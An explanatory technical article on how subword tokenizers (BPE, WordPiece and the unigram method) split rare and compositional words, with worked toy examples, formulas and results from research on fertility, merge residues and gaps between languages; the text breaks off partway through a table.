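# How subword tokenizers split words, and what the splits do to rare and compositional terms

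## Words, tokens and the rare-word problem

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Vocabularies run from about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025).

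Most common English words have their own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Any other word is a split word, which the tokenizer represents with two or more tokens. Haslett and Cai (2025) show in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* that OpenAI's GPT tokenizers split "encodings" into "enc" and "odings". Each of these is a fragment, a token that is only part of a word. A linguist would instead split the word into morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning or grammar: "en", "cod(e)", "ing" and "s".

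### Too many words for any list

Neural translation systems of the early 2010s had one vocabulary entry per word, and the trouble with that design is that the supply of words never runs out. Jurafsky and Martin count about 31,000 distinct words in Shakespeare's 884,000 running words, 2 million in a corpus of 440 million, and 13 million in Google's trillion-word collection, even though that last count leaves out every word with fewer than 40 occurrences. The growth roughly follows Heaps' law,

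$$|V| = kN^{\beta},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of distinct words, $N$ the length of the text and $k$ a constant. Estimates of $\beta$ often fall between 0.44 and 0.56. At $\beta = 0.5$, a hundred times more text brings ten times more distinct words. Grammatical words such as "of" stop arriving early on. Names and technical terms keep coming.

Most of these words are also very rare. Haslett and Cai note that roughly half the distinct words in any dataset occur in it exactly once, and that in very large datasets the share is, if anything, higher. Collecting more text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it adds examples of some rare words but also introduces new words with only one example each.

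A network that scores every vocabulary entry at every step gets slower as the vocabulary grows, so designers had to limit its size. In *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) reported that designers usually kept only the 30,000 to 80,000 most frequent words. All other words became a single "unknown" symbol, *unk*. In their example, the French output for an English sentence about the removal of an "ecotax portico" in the town of Pont-de-Buis began "Le unk de unk à unk". With a French vocabulary of 40,000 words, the test sentences contained an average of 1.33 unknown words each.

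Luong and colleagues worked around this by training the system to output, with each unknown, a pointer to the matching source word, which a dictionary could then translate. This added up to 2.8 points of BLEU, a 100-point score of overlap with a human translation. But dictionary lookup requires words to match one to one across languages, and often they don't. For example, German has a single compound for "sewage water treatment plant". Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) raised this objection in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, the paper that brought subword tokens into general use.

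The paper also contains evidence that a longer word list would not have helped much. Two of its English–German systems differed only in how many words they kept whole, 50,000 in one and 500,000 in the other. Both split the remaining words into pairs of letters. For words between those two ranks, the system with the longer list got much worse as the words got rarer, then recovered at rank 500,000, where it switched to letter pairs. A word at rank 50,000 had occurred 60 times in training, but a word at rank 500,000 had occurred only twice, which gave the network little from which to learn a useful vector for that word.

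### The case for subword units

Sennrich and colleagues started by observing that a competent translator can often handle an unfamiliar word by translating its parts. Among 100 rare words from their German training data, they found 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with a transparent ending, such as *süßlich*, "sweetish". Most of these are compositional terms, words whose meaning can largely be worked out from their parts. Translators can often carry names over letter by letter.

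To find the parts, they adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. The attraction is plain from their counts for the German side of the training text:

| Unit | Running tokens | Distinct tokens | Unknown tokens in a test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
| Morphemes, as found by the program Morfessor | 109 million | 544,000 | 237 |
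| BPE tokens | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |
| Single characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |

BPE cut the vocabulary by a factor of nearly 28 and lengthened the text by only 12%. Translation of rare words also improved over a dictionary system. A score that balances missed words against wrong ones rose from 36.8% to 41.8% into German and from 26.5% to 29.7% into Russian. For words absent from training, the score rose from 6.6% to 18.3% into Russian but fell from 36.8% to 33.6% into German, because many of those words were names and copying them was already a good strategy.

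The fragments could produce a correct translation even when they did not match the word's morphemes. One system correctly produced the German for "health research institutes" from the pieces *Gesundheits*, *forsch*, *ungsinstitu* and *ten*. The same approach turned "asinine situation" into *Asinin-Situation*, which is not a German word.

The success may owe less to meaningful parts than the original argument suggests. In *Assessing the Importance of Frequency versus Compositionality for Subword-based Tokenization in NMT*, Wolleb, Silvestri and colleagues (2023) replaced words with codes from Huffman's compression method. As in BPE, frequent words got one symbol and rarer words several, but the symbols were unrelated to spelling, so words that shared a symbol were otherwise unrelated. Translation systems trained on these codes still reached 90–95% of BPE's scores. For text as a whole, giving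 frequent words short codes seems to account for most of BPE's performance. This is weaker evidence about rare words, because an overall score can hide a large loss on a small share of the text. Rare and unseen words made up only 9–11% of the text in the test sets of Sennrich and colleagues.

Subword units solved the unknown-word problem. Most current tokenizers build their tokens from the 256 possible bytes, so they can represent any string. The drawback is that a rare word has no entry of its own. The model stores no vector for "encodings", only one for "enc" and one for "odings", and it reuses each vector in all of that fragment's host words. A fragment's host words are the words whose tokenization contains it, so "encodified" and "encodification" are also hosts of "enc". Hosts can be unrelated or even belong to different languages. For example, the GPT tokenizers split French *lapin*,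 "rabbit", into "lap" and "in".

### How often words split, and how to read the splits

The usual measure of how much a tokenizer splits words is fertility, the average number of tokens per word, which cannot fall below 1 for text that divides into words. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, also measures the proportion of words that need two or more tokens. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, has a fertility of 1.3 in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German. The older GPT-2 tokenizer averages 7.5 tokens per Hindi word.

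Common words dominate any average over running text, so the English fertility of 1.3 tokens per word understates how many distinct words are split. Haslett and Cai sampled from the 50,000 most frequent words in each of 41 languages and found that about a third of the English words were split, as were more than half of the words in every other language. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) measured 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, or between two and three tokens per word, for 10,000 words drawn at random from WordNet, a large English lexical database. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) also warns that fertility correlates only weakly with model performance.

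How a word splits depends on the tokenizer. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 tokens in Fuyu, 5 in Gemini, 6 in GPT-5 and 9 in the first Llama models. Tokenizers also change within a model family. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than those in earlier Claude models.

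Published splits use marks to show whether a piece begins or continues a word, but the conventions conflict. In WordPiece, as Google's BERT model uses it, "##al" continues a word and plain "al" begins one. In most notation for BPE, a leading underscore stands for a preceding space, so "\_al" begins a word and plain "al" usually continues one. The underscore predates its use in BPE notation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) uses it to split "Jet makers feud" into "\_J et \_makers \_fe ud". *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) describes a software package that treats the space as an ordinary symbol and prints it as a character that looks like an underscore.

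These marks make "\_al" and "al" different tokens with separate vectors, and nothing in the design links them. In GPT-4's tokenizer, "\_bat" occurs in "baton" and "bathe", while "bat" occurs in "verbatim". Capital letters have a similar effect. Jurafsky and Martin observe that GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "anyhow" as one token after a space but splits it into "Any" and "how" at the start of a sentence.

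### A split word inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the outline in Jurafsky and Martin is enough to follow how one processes "encodings". The tokenizer splits the word into "\_enc" and "odings" and gives the model a number for each. Each number selects a row in a large table. That row is the token's input embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token appears.

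Each vector then passes up through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Every position in the text has its own running vector, and each layer computes an update and adds it on. A layer has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. In simplified form, its output at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from position $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when position $j$ is a good match for what position $i$ is looking up. The second part, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

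Because of the condition $j \le i$, a left-to-right model has no information about "odings" at the position of "\_enc", where the word could still turn out to be "encodified". The model can combine the whole word into one representation only when it reaches the last fragment. Researchers call this process detokenization. BERT and similar models read in both directions, so they don't have this limit.

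At the top of the stack the model compares the final vector $h$ with an output vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_{s} e^{u_s \cdot h}}.$$

To write "encodings" the model has to pick "\_enc", add it to the text, run again, and then pick "odings".

A model's "representation" of a word can mean its input embedding, its internal vector at some layer, or its output vector, and their quality can differ for the same word. (Some models use one table for both input and output.) Haslett and Cai point out that averaging the input embeddings of "lap" and "in", the pieces of the French word "lapin" (rabbit), would yield little about rabbits and plenty about sitting in laps. The internal vectors a few layers up can reflect that the sentence is in French. A model may also produce a good internal vector for a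 word it reads, yet score the word's fragments badly when it has to write them.

### Three causes of harm

A model may handle a split word badly because the word is rare rather than because it was split. The model sees a rare word in few contexts during training, and those may be unrepresentative. This would hurt a word with its own token just as much, as the 500,000-word translation system showed.

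Ambiguous fragments are a different problem. The token "lap" is frequent and well trained, but the words that contain it have little in common, and only the surrounding tokens can show which one is meant. This can happen even with everyday words, such as *lapin* in French.

The fragments may also be seldom trained. Sennrich and colleagues mention in a footnote that BPE created the token "safeguar" on the way to "safeguard", after which every occurrence in the training text was merged into the longer token and none remained for the shorter one. They found no such token in their test text and thought the problem was easy to fix. But if one does appear in a word, the model has to use a vector that has barely been trained.

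A fragment is seldom both ambiguous and undertrained, because a fragment that appears in many words gets a lot of training. The effect of rarity is harder to separate from the effect of splitting, because tokenizers split words according to frequency. Even within the 10,000 most common English words, Roberts and colleagues found that the rarer ones take more tokens. An experiment that finds split words doing worse than whole ones may therefore have measured only the effect of rarity, unless it matches the words for frequency or keeps the word fixed and changes the split.

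## How a tokenizer decides where a word breaks

A developer builds the tokenizer before training the model. A training procedure takes a large sample of text and produces a vocabulary of a chosen size, and an encoding procedure uses that vocabulary to split new text. Both procedures use only spelling and counts, not meaning, so a word splits the same way in every sentence as long as its capitalization and the space before it stay the same.

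Most tokenizers use one of three algorithms. BPE is the most popular, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Tokenization algorithms*, and models that use it include Llama, Gemma and Qwen2. T5 and Pegasus use unigram, and BERT and its relatives use WordPiece.

### Byte-pair encoding

BPE starts from single characters. It counts every pair of adjacent symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever that pair occurs, and then counts again. In the version that Sennrich and colleagues introduced, the number of merges is the only setting, and the vocabulary size equals the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. Their version does not allow merges across word boundaries, so it can run on just a list of distinct words with their counts.

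To illustrate the procedure, suppose a small corpus contains "social" 10 times, "society" 8 times, "local" 5 times and "vocal" 4 times. The most frequent pair is "o" + "c", which occurs once in each of these 27 words, so the tokenizer merges it first. When two pairs tie, the tokenizer merges the one that occurs first in the list.

| Merge | New token | Count | social ×10 | society ×8 | local ×5 | vocal ×4 |
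|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | s o c i a l | s o c i e t y | l o c a l | v o c a l |
| 1 | oc | 27 | s oc i a l | s oc i e t y | l oc a l | v oc a l |
| 2 | al | 19 | s oc i al | s oc i e t y | l oc al | v oc al |
| 3 | soc | 18 | soc i al | soc i e t y | l oc al | v oc al |
| 4 | soci | 18 | soci al | soci e t y | l oc al | v oc al |
| 5 | social | 10 | social | soci e t y | l oc al | v oc al |
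| 6 | ocal | 9 | social | soci e t y | l ocal | v ocal |
| 7 | socie | 8 | social | socie t y | l ocal | v ocal |
| 8 | societ | 8 | social | societ y | l ocal | v ocal |
| 9 | society | 8 | social | society | l ocal | v ocal |

At merge 3, "s" + "oc" and "oc" + "i" tie at 18 occurrences each. At merge 7, three pairs inside "society" tie at 8 occurrences each. After nine merges, the vocabulary has 19 tokens, made up of the ten original letters and nine merged tokens, and the corpus has shrunk from 161 letters to 36 tokens.

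To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For "societal", which is not in the corpus, merge 1 gives s oc i e t a l, and merge 2 joins the last two letters into "al". Merges 3 and 4 build "soci", which leaves soci e t al. Merge 5 applies only when "soci" comes directly before "al", and merge 6 only when "oc" does, so both are skipped. Merges 7 and 8 extend "soci" to "societ". Merge 9 is skipped because the word has no "y". The result is "societ" + "al".

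Neither "societ" nor "al" occurs as a token in the training text after all the merges, although the split looks good because a linguist would also separate "-al". Merge 9 turned every "societ" into "society", and merges 5 and 6 absorbed every "al" into "social" or "ocal". Both are merge residues, tokens that were frequent while the algorithm was building the vocabulary but are rare or absent in the final text. A model trained on this corpus would have a vector for each but no examples to learn it from. Only five of the 19 tokens still occur in the corpus: "social", "society", "ocal", "l" and "v".

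The split of "societal" also depends on how many merges the designer chose and which other words were in the corpus. If the designer had stopped after six merges, the split would be soci + e + t + al. If "local" and "vocal" had been missing from the corpus, "al" would never have become a token, and the split would be societ + a + l. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes a BPE vocabulary as a ranked list that the designer cuts off at an arbitrary point. In the paper's example, "hello" is one token if it ranks above the cutoff and "he" + "llo" if it ranks below.

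Real vocabularies are built from far more text than this toy example, with tens of thousands of merges. They usually include "social" as a single token, and may well include "societal" too. Haslett and Cai found that GPT-4's tokenizer has single tokens for "telecommunications", "interdisciplinary" and "disproportionately", so the only safe way to learn how a real tokenizer splits a word is to run it.

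A tokenizer that starts from bytes works the same way. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for example, consists of the 256 possible bytes, 50,000 tokens formed by merges and one end-of-text marker, as Hugging Face explains.

### WordPiece

WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs, but it ranks them differently. The score usually given is

$$\text{score}(a,b) = \frac{\text{count}(ab)}{\text{count}(a)\times \text{count}(b)}.$$

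Dividing a pair's count by the counts of its parts favours parts that occur together more often than chance would predict. *WordPiece tokenization*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, gives the example of "un" + "##able", which may not be merged even if the pair is very frequent, because each half also occurs in many other words. The pair "hu" + "##gging" would merge early, since neither half is common elsewhere.

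The difference is large even on the toy corpus. The pair "o" + "c" occurs 27 times, but so does each letter, so its score is 27/(27 × 27), or 1/27. The pair "e" + "t" occurs only 8 times, but each letter also occurs only 8 times, always in "society", so its score is 8/(8 × 8), or 1/8. WordPiece therefore merges "e" and "t" first. After nine merges, it has built "so", "##et" and "##al" but neither "social" nor "society", and it splits "societal" into five tokens: so + ##c + ##i + ##et + ##al.

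Preferring rare parts that always occur together can waste vocabulary space. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for computer code, trained all three algorithms on the same data. The WordPiece vocabulary contained many long variable names as single tokens, including one of about 60 characters. WordPiece's score would favour strings like these.

The formula is partly guesswork, because Google never released the program that trained BERT's vocabulary. Hugging Face presents the score as its best guess from the published literature. According to the summary in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020), the original method judged each possible merge by how well a simple language model would then fit the text, with shortcuts because testing every merge was too slow. Hugging Face's own software doesn't use the score when it trains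 a "WordPiece" tokenizer, but runs BPE and changes only the encoding.

The encoding stage is much better documented. WordPiece discards the list of merges and keeps only the finished vocabulary. It finds the longest token that matches the beginning of the word, cuts there, and repeats with the rest. In *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) give the example of "johanson", which may become "johan" + "##son". They note that Chinese word-splitting programs have used the same longest-match rule since the 1980s.

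Two tokenizers with the same vocabulary can split a word differently. In Hugging Face's toy example, the vocabulary contains "hu", "hug", "##gs" and "##s". Longest match splits "hugs" into "hug" + "##s", while replaying the merges gives "hu" + "##gs".

Longest match never revises an earlier cut. If no token fits the next part of a word, the whole word becomes a single unknown symbol, even if the first few cuts succeeded. This happens to "bum" in the same toy vocabulary, which contains "b" and "##u" but not "##m". A BPE tokenizer that starts from bytes cannot fail in this way.

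### The unigram method

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, introduced a method that works in the opposite direction. It begins with far too many candidate tokens and removes the least useful ones. It also gives every token $x$ a probability $p(x)$, and treats the probability of a split as the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(x_i).$$

This is a "unigram" model because each token's probability ignores the tokens around it. Training goes as follows.

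1. Collect a large seed vocabulary, typically all the characters and the most frequent longer strings.
2. Estimate the token probabilities that best fit the training text. Since nobody knows the right splits in advance, the program alternates between weighing all possible splits under the current probabilities and re-estimating the probabilities from those weighted splits.
3. For each token, compute how much worse the fit would become without it.
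4. Keep the most useful tokens, for example the top 80%, along with all single characters. Return to step 2 until the vocabulary is small enough.

The third step depends on which other tokens could replace a token. In Hugging Face's example corpus of "hug", "pug", "pun", "bun" and "hugs", removing "pu" hardly matters because "pug" can still be split into "p" and "ug". Removing "ug" matters a lot because three of the five words rely on it.

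*Where to cut, how deep* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers for written chemical structures, lists the default settings in SentencePiece, the usual software for this method. The seed vocabulary has a million pieces of up to 16 characters, and each round keeps 75% of the remaining pieces. At that rate, it takes about twelve rounds to reduce the vocabulary to 32,000 pieces.

The tokenizer encodes a word using its most probable split. An eight-letter word such as "societal" has 128 possible splits, and the count doubles with each further letter, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without listing them all. Suppose that "societ" has probability 0.00001, "soci" 0.0005, "et" 0.004 and "al" 0.01. Then "societ" + "al" has probability 0.0000001, and "soci" + "et" + "al" has 0.00000002, so the tokenizer picks the two-token split. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below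 1, which favours splits with fewer tokens. But if "societ" were ten times rarer, the tokenizer would pick the three-token split.

On the toy corpus, pruning would probably remove "societ". It occurs only inside "society", which is already a single token, so removing it would barely change the likelihood the model assigns to the corpus. Bostrom and Durrett count this as an advantage of the unigram method, which evaluates all its tokens together in every round, whereas BPE can never remove a token once it has merged it.

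Probabilities also make it easy to produce several splits of the same text. Kudo shows five ways to write "Hello World" with one vocabulary, among them "\_Hell" + "o" + "\_world" and "\_H" + "ello" + "\_world". Each split gives the model a different sequence of numbers. In normal use the tokenizer always returns the same split, called the canonical tokenization. Kudo wanted to vary the splits during training so that a model would learn how they relate.

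### Why the splits miss the morphemes

None of these procedures has a rule about morphemes, so they find one only if it happens to be a frequent string in the right places. In the toy corpus, BPE split "local" into "l" + "ocal" and "vocal" into "v" + "ocal". A linguist would divide them into "loc" + "al" and "voc" + "al", with roots that mean "place" and "voice". At merge 6, "oc" + "al" had a count of 9 because it occurs in both words, while "l" + "oc" had a count of 5 and "v" + "oc" a count of 4, so BPE merged "oc" and "al".

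Real tokenizers do the same, splitting "encodings" into enc + odings. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model will often receive "encoding" as encod + ing, but Haslett and Cai found that the GPT tokenizers also produce enc + od + ification and enc + od + ified. The three splits that begin with enc cut the root "code" in two, and "odings" hides the suffix that "encodings" shares with thousands of other words.

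BPE is especially likely to merge common suffixes into longer tokens. A suffix such as "-ly" follows so many different letters that BPE keeps finding frequent pairs that include it. Bostrom and Durrett point out that the suffix usually stays in the vocabulary but that the encoder nearly always merges it into a longer token. Their BPE tokenizer split "furiously" into fur + iously and "tricycles" into t + ric + y + cles. Their unigram tokenizer produced fur + ious + ly and tri + cycle + s. The unigram split of "furiously" is better, but it still starts with "fur", which is unrelated to "fury".

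When longest match cuts a word too late, it also splits the rest of the word badly. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, report that BERT's tokenizer splits "saltshaker" into salts + ##hak + ##er. The first token takes the "s" from "shaker", leaving "haker", which is not a word. They also found that "hitchhiking" becomes hitch + ##hi + ##king, where the last token has no connection with kings, and "tomfoolery" becomes tom + ##fo + ##ole + ##ry. Some splits are right, such as ash + ##tray and loaf + ##ing.

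Bostrom and Durrett compared the breaks in their English splits with those in a hand-made database of morphemes, weighting each word by its frequency in Wikipedia. With BPE, 38.6% of the breaks fell on a morpheme boundary, compared with 62.2% with the unigram method. Both methods missed most of the boundaries in the database, with BPE putting a break at only 12.9% of them and the unigram method at 20.1%. The harmonic mean of these two measures was 19.3% for BPE and 30.3% for the unigram method.

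Those figures are low partly because a tokenizer that keeps a common word such as "teacher" whole is counted as missing the boundary before "-er", even though a model with a token for the whole word doesn't need that boundary. For words that are split, the share of breaks that fall in the right place is a more useful measure, and most of BPE's breaks fell in the wrong place.

A token can be informative without being a morpheme. Haslett and Cai took pairs of words from 41 languages that shared both a token and a morpheme, and checked whether the two were the same string. They matched in only 21% of cases for GPT-2, 32% for GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4o. In the other cases, the shared token, such as "enc", pointed to a related word but was not the shared morpheme. A program identified the morphemes and will have made some errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The rise from one generation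 to the next is probably real, since larger vocabularies have room for longer and more specific tokens.

### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

Bostrom and Durrett then tested whether better-placed breaks lead to better models. For each of the two methods, they trained one BERT-style model from scratch on English Wikipedia and another on Japanese Wikipedia, all with vocabularies of 20,000 tokens. The unigram models did better on every task. The gains in English were small, with exact answers on a reading test rising from 80.6% to 81.8% and accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rising from 81.4% to 82.8%. On a Japanese question-answering test, the score rose from 41.4% to 53.7%.

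For a time this was the main evidence that BPE was the wrong choice, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The comparison used only one model for each method and language, because training more would have taken too much computing time, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap. The large Japanese result is also hard to interpret because Japanese puts no spaces between words, so the two methods differed in where words begin and end as well as in how they split them. In Kudo's original translation experiments, BPE and the unigram method scored about the same when each used a single split per sentence.

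A later study supports the ranking but not the explanation. Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, trained 72 small BERT-style models in Telugu, Hindi and English. Some of their tokenizers first cut words into morphemes with the program Morfessor and then learned tokens from the pieces. If morphemes were what mattered, this step should have removed most of the difference between the two algorithms. These are the average scores in Telugu, a language that builds long words from many parts:

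| Tokenizer | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 50,277 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| BPE after Morfessor | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Unigram | 73.3 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| Unigram after Morfessor | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.6 |

Splitting words at morphemes before applying BPE improved its score by about two points, while switching to the unigram method improved it by seven to twelve. Tokenizers that aligned better with morphemes tended to do somewhat better on grammatical tasks such as labelling parts of speech, but the choice of algorithm mattered more.

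This result also calls for caution. The models were tiny, with only 8.5 million parameters outside their embeddings. BPE outscored a single-character tokenizer by less than half a point at every size, which is strange for a method that works well elsewhere, so something in the set-up may have held BPE back.

The unigram method has no clear advantage in reducing the number of tokens. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found that BPE needed slightly fewer tokens across languages, and that SentencePiece's version of the unigram method needed the most of any type tested. *MinGram* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Models need less computation to process fewer tokens, but token count is a poor guide to quality. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Schmidt and colleagues, which found that fewer tokens don't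 necessarily lead to better performance. Vemula and colleagues likewise found no correlation between the number of tokens and their models' scores.

*MinGram* (June 2026) reports that nearly all modern language models still use BPE. Convenience may explain this better than quality does. Land (2025), in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, observes that Kudo's paper only outlines Unigram training, that online tutorials often oversimplify it and get it wrong, and that the only authoritative implementation is a complicated C++ program. Both papers offer simpler versions that sacrifice some statistical fit to encode text in fewer tokens.

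There is fairly good evidence that the unigram method places breaks better than BPE. The evidence that this produces better models is much weaker and comes from small BERT-style systems. A current large model almost certainly uses a BPE tokenizer, whose fragments will often cut across morphemes.

### Vocabulary size and language

A tokenizer with a bigger vocabulary splits fewer words, and vocabularies have grown. BERT's has 30,522 tokens. Haslett and Cai count 50,257 in GPT-2's, 100,256 in GPT-4's and 199,998 in GPT-4o's.

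English has gained little from this growth. Each of the three GPT tokenizers splits about a third of common English words, and English was the only one of Haslett and Cai's 41 languages in which most words stayed whole. On a longer list, the 57,531 English words that occur in more than one film or television show in a subtitle database, all three tokenizers split about two thirds. The longer list includes more rare words, and most of those are missing even from GPT-4o's vocabulary, which is four times the size of GPT-2's.

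Much of the extra space seems to have gone to other scripts. GPT-4's tokenizer uses four tokens for the three-letter Arabic word for "corn", and GPT-4o's uses two. To get four tokens from three letters, the tokenizer must split a letter, which is possible because each Arabic letter takes two bytes. Fragments that small carry very little information. In Haslett and Cai's sample, 63% of the Arabic words began with the same byte.

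The gap between languages remains wide in newer models. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) measured it for the tokenizer of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, by comparing token counts for the same texts in English and 111 other languages. Hindi needs more than four times as many tokens as English. Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many, although its texts have about as many characters as the English ones. If an English token covers four or five characters on average, Odia needs roughly two tokens per character.

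This ratio is a different measure from the share of words that split. If every word in a language became two tokens, its split share would be 100% but its ratio would be fairly modest. Odia's ratio of ten means that its words break into many tiny pieces, often smaller than a letter.

Mehta and colleagues found that the amount of text a language has online affects how severely tokenizers split its words, but that its script is a stronger predictor. Hindi has plenty of text, but tokenizers split it far more severely than many smaller languages in the Latin alphabet. Official support for a language doesn't guarantee fewer splits. Qwen3 supports Odia and Burmese, yet its tokenizer breaks them up more severely than Māori and Amharic, which it does not support.

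The algorithm merges sequences that are frequent in the tokenizer's training text, which is mostly in the Latin alphabet. A script that is rare in that text gets few merges, so its words stay close to raw bytes. The number of bytes per character also differs, since an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte while an Odia letter or a Chinese character takes three. Even with no merges, an unaccented Latin word would split only into letters. Developers can add tokens for a neglected language later, but they then have to find vectors for those tokens.

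The choice of text used to train a tokenizer can therefore matter a great deal. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 25 pairs of tokenizers by training otherwise identical models on them. The tokenizers in each pair differed in one choice. The largest effect came from training the tokenizer on English alone, which made the models worse at predicting text on average across 31 languages. Part of that loss may have come from seeing less text, since every model trained on the same number of tokens, and those tokens cover less text when the tokenizer cuts it into smaller pieces.

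## What a fragment's vector learns

Fragments such as "soci" and "al" rarely both appear in too many words and get too little training, although these two problems are commonly given together as the reason models handle split words badly. A fragment gets its training from the words that the tokenizer actually splits into pieces that include it. The letters "soci" occur in "social", "society" and "associate", but if each of those words has its own token, the token "soci" hardly ever occurs in the training text.

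A tokenizer with a real vocabulary probably uses "al" as a fragment in many words, because English has more words ending in "-al" than the vocabulary is likely to store whole. It's hard to guess how many words use "soci" as a fragment without counting them.

### How much one rare word contributes

During training, a program measures the model's prediction error on a batch of text, computes how each number in the model affects that error (the gradient), and changes each number slightly to reduce it. A token's input embedding affects predictions only in passages where the token occurs, so only those passages contribute to its updates. Grouped by host word, the total update to the embedding $e_t$ of a fragment $t$ is roughly

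$$\Delta e_t \approx -\eta \sum_{w \in H(t)} n_w\, \bar{g}_w,$$

where $H(t)$ is the set of host words, $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the training text, $\bar{g}_w$ is the average gradient that $e_t$ receives from those occurrences, and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula is approximate because the gradients change as the model learns, and because most training programs also rescale them.

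Suppose a fragment occurs 10,000 times and one rare word supplies 20 of those occurrences. The rare word then accounts for 20/10,000, or 0.2%, of the updates. To see what this does to the vector, imagine that each host word has an ideal vector $v_w$ for the fragment, and that the error grows with the squared distance from it. The embedding would settle at the average of these ideals, weighted by frequency:

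$$e_t^{*} = \frac{\sum_{w} n_w v_w}{\sum_{w} n_w}.$$

The rare word would move this average only 0.2% of the way from the other hosts' ideal vector towards its own. Its real influence may be somewhat larger, because a model makes bigger errors around rare words and bigger errors produce bigger gradients. If the rare word's gradients were five times the usual size, its 20 occurrences would count as much as 100 ordinary ones, and its share would rise to about 1%.

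The rare word might not do better with its own token. All 20 updates to that token's vector would come from the word itself, but 20 is very few for a vector that starts out random. The shared fragment's vector also gets 9,980 updates from other words. Many of those updates will help if most of the other words are related to the rare one (as with "enc" in "encodings" and "encodified"), but if the words have nothing in common, the vector will mostly reflect the others. The 20 occurrences also train the model's upper layers, which can learn what the fragments mean in combination even if the embedding hardly changes.

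### Tokens left over from merging

The token "societ" in the previous section's toy corpus was a merge residue, and real vocabularies contain thousands of them. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives "\_includ", "\_delet" and "\_tremend" as examples from the tokenizer of the Qwen models. BPE needed "\_includ" to build "\_include", "\_includes" and "\_including". Once those words had their own tokens, "\_includ" rarely appeared outside misspellings and other unusual text.

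A token can be part of many longer tokens without being a residue. *Scaffold-BPE* (Lian, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "zona" with "ing" in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Nearly every "zona" in the training text is inside the token "Arizona". Many longer tokens contain "ing", but it is still frequent as a separate token because English has so many other words with that ending, such as "connecting", which is split into connect + ing.

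LiteToken separates the two cases with a ratio and an entropy score. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2},$$

where $F_1$ counts how often the token occurs by itself in the finished tokenized text, and $F_2$ counts the occurrences of all the longer tokens built from it. If "\_includ" occurred 1,000 times by itself and 199,000 times inside longer tokens, its ratio would be 0.005.

A low ratio isn't enough, because some useful tokens have one too. "Import" and "math" are complete words that also occur inside many longer tokens, and the same goes for prefixes and suffixes such as "re" and "ous". What sets these apart is the variety of their neighbours. Only a few tokens are likely to follow "includ", such as "e", "ing" and "ed", while "re" can come before hundreds. LiteToken therefore computes the entropy of the tokens that come directly after each token $t$,

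$$S_{\text{right}}(t) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid t)\log p(s \mid t),$$

where $p(s \mid t)$ is the share of $t$'s occurrences that have $s$ as the next token. It does the same for the tokens that come before, and keeps the smaller of the two values. A token counts as a residue if both its ratio and its entropy score are low.

For standard BPE tokenizers, the thresholds are a ratio of 0.25 and an entropy of 4.0. That entropy corresponds to about 55 equally likely neighbours if the logarithm is natural, or 16 if it is to base 2. For tokenizers in the format of tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, the thresholds are 0.05 and 3.5. This format doesn't record which pair of tokens produced each merge, so a token can form in several ways and the counts come out differently. Sun and colleagues took their counts from a large English web corpus and examined only tokens made of unaccented characters:

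| Tokenizer | Tokens examined | Low ratio | Low ratio and low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 107,963 | 6.0% | 4.1% |
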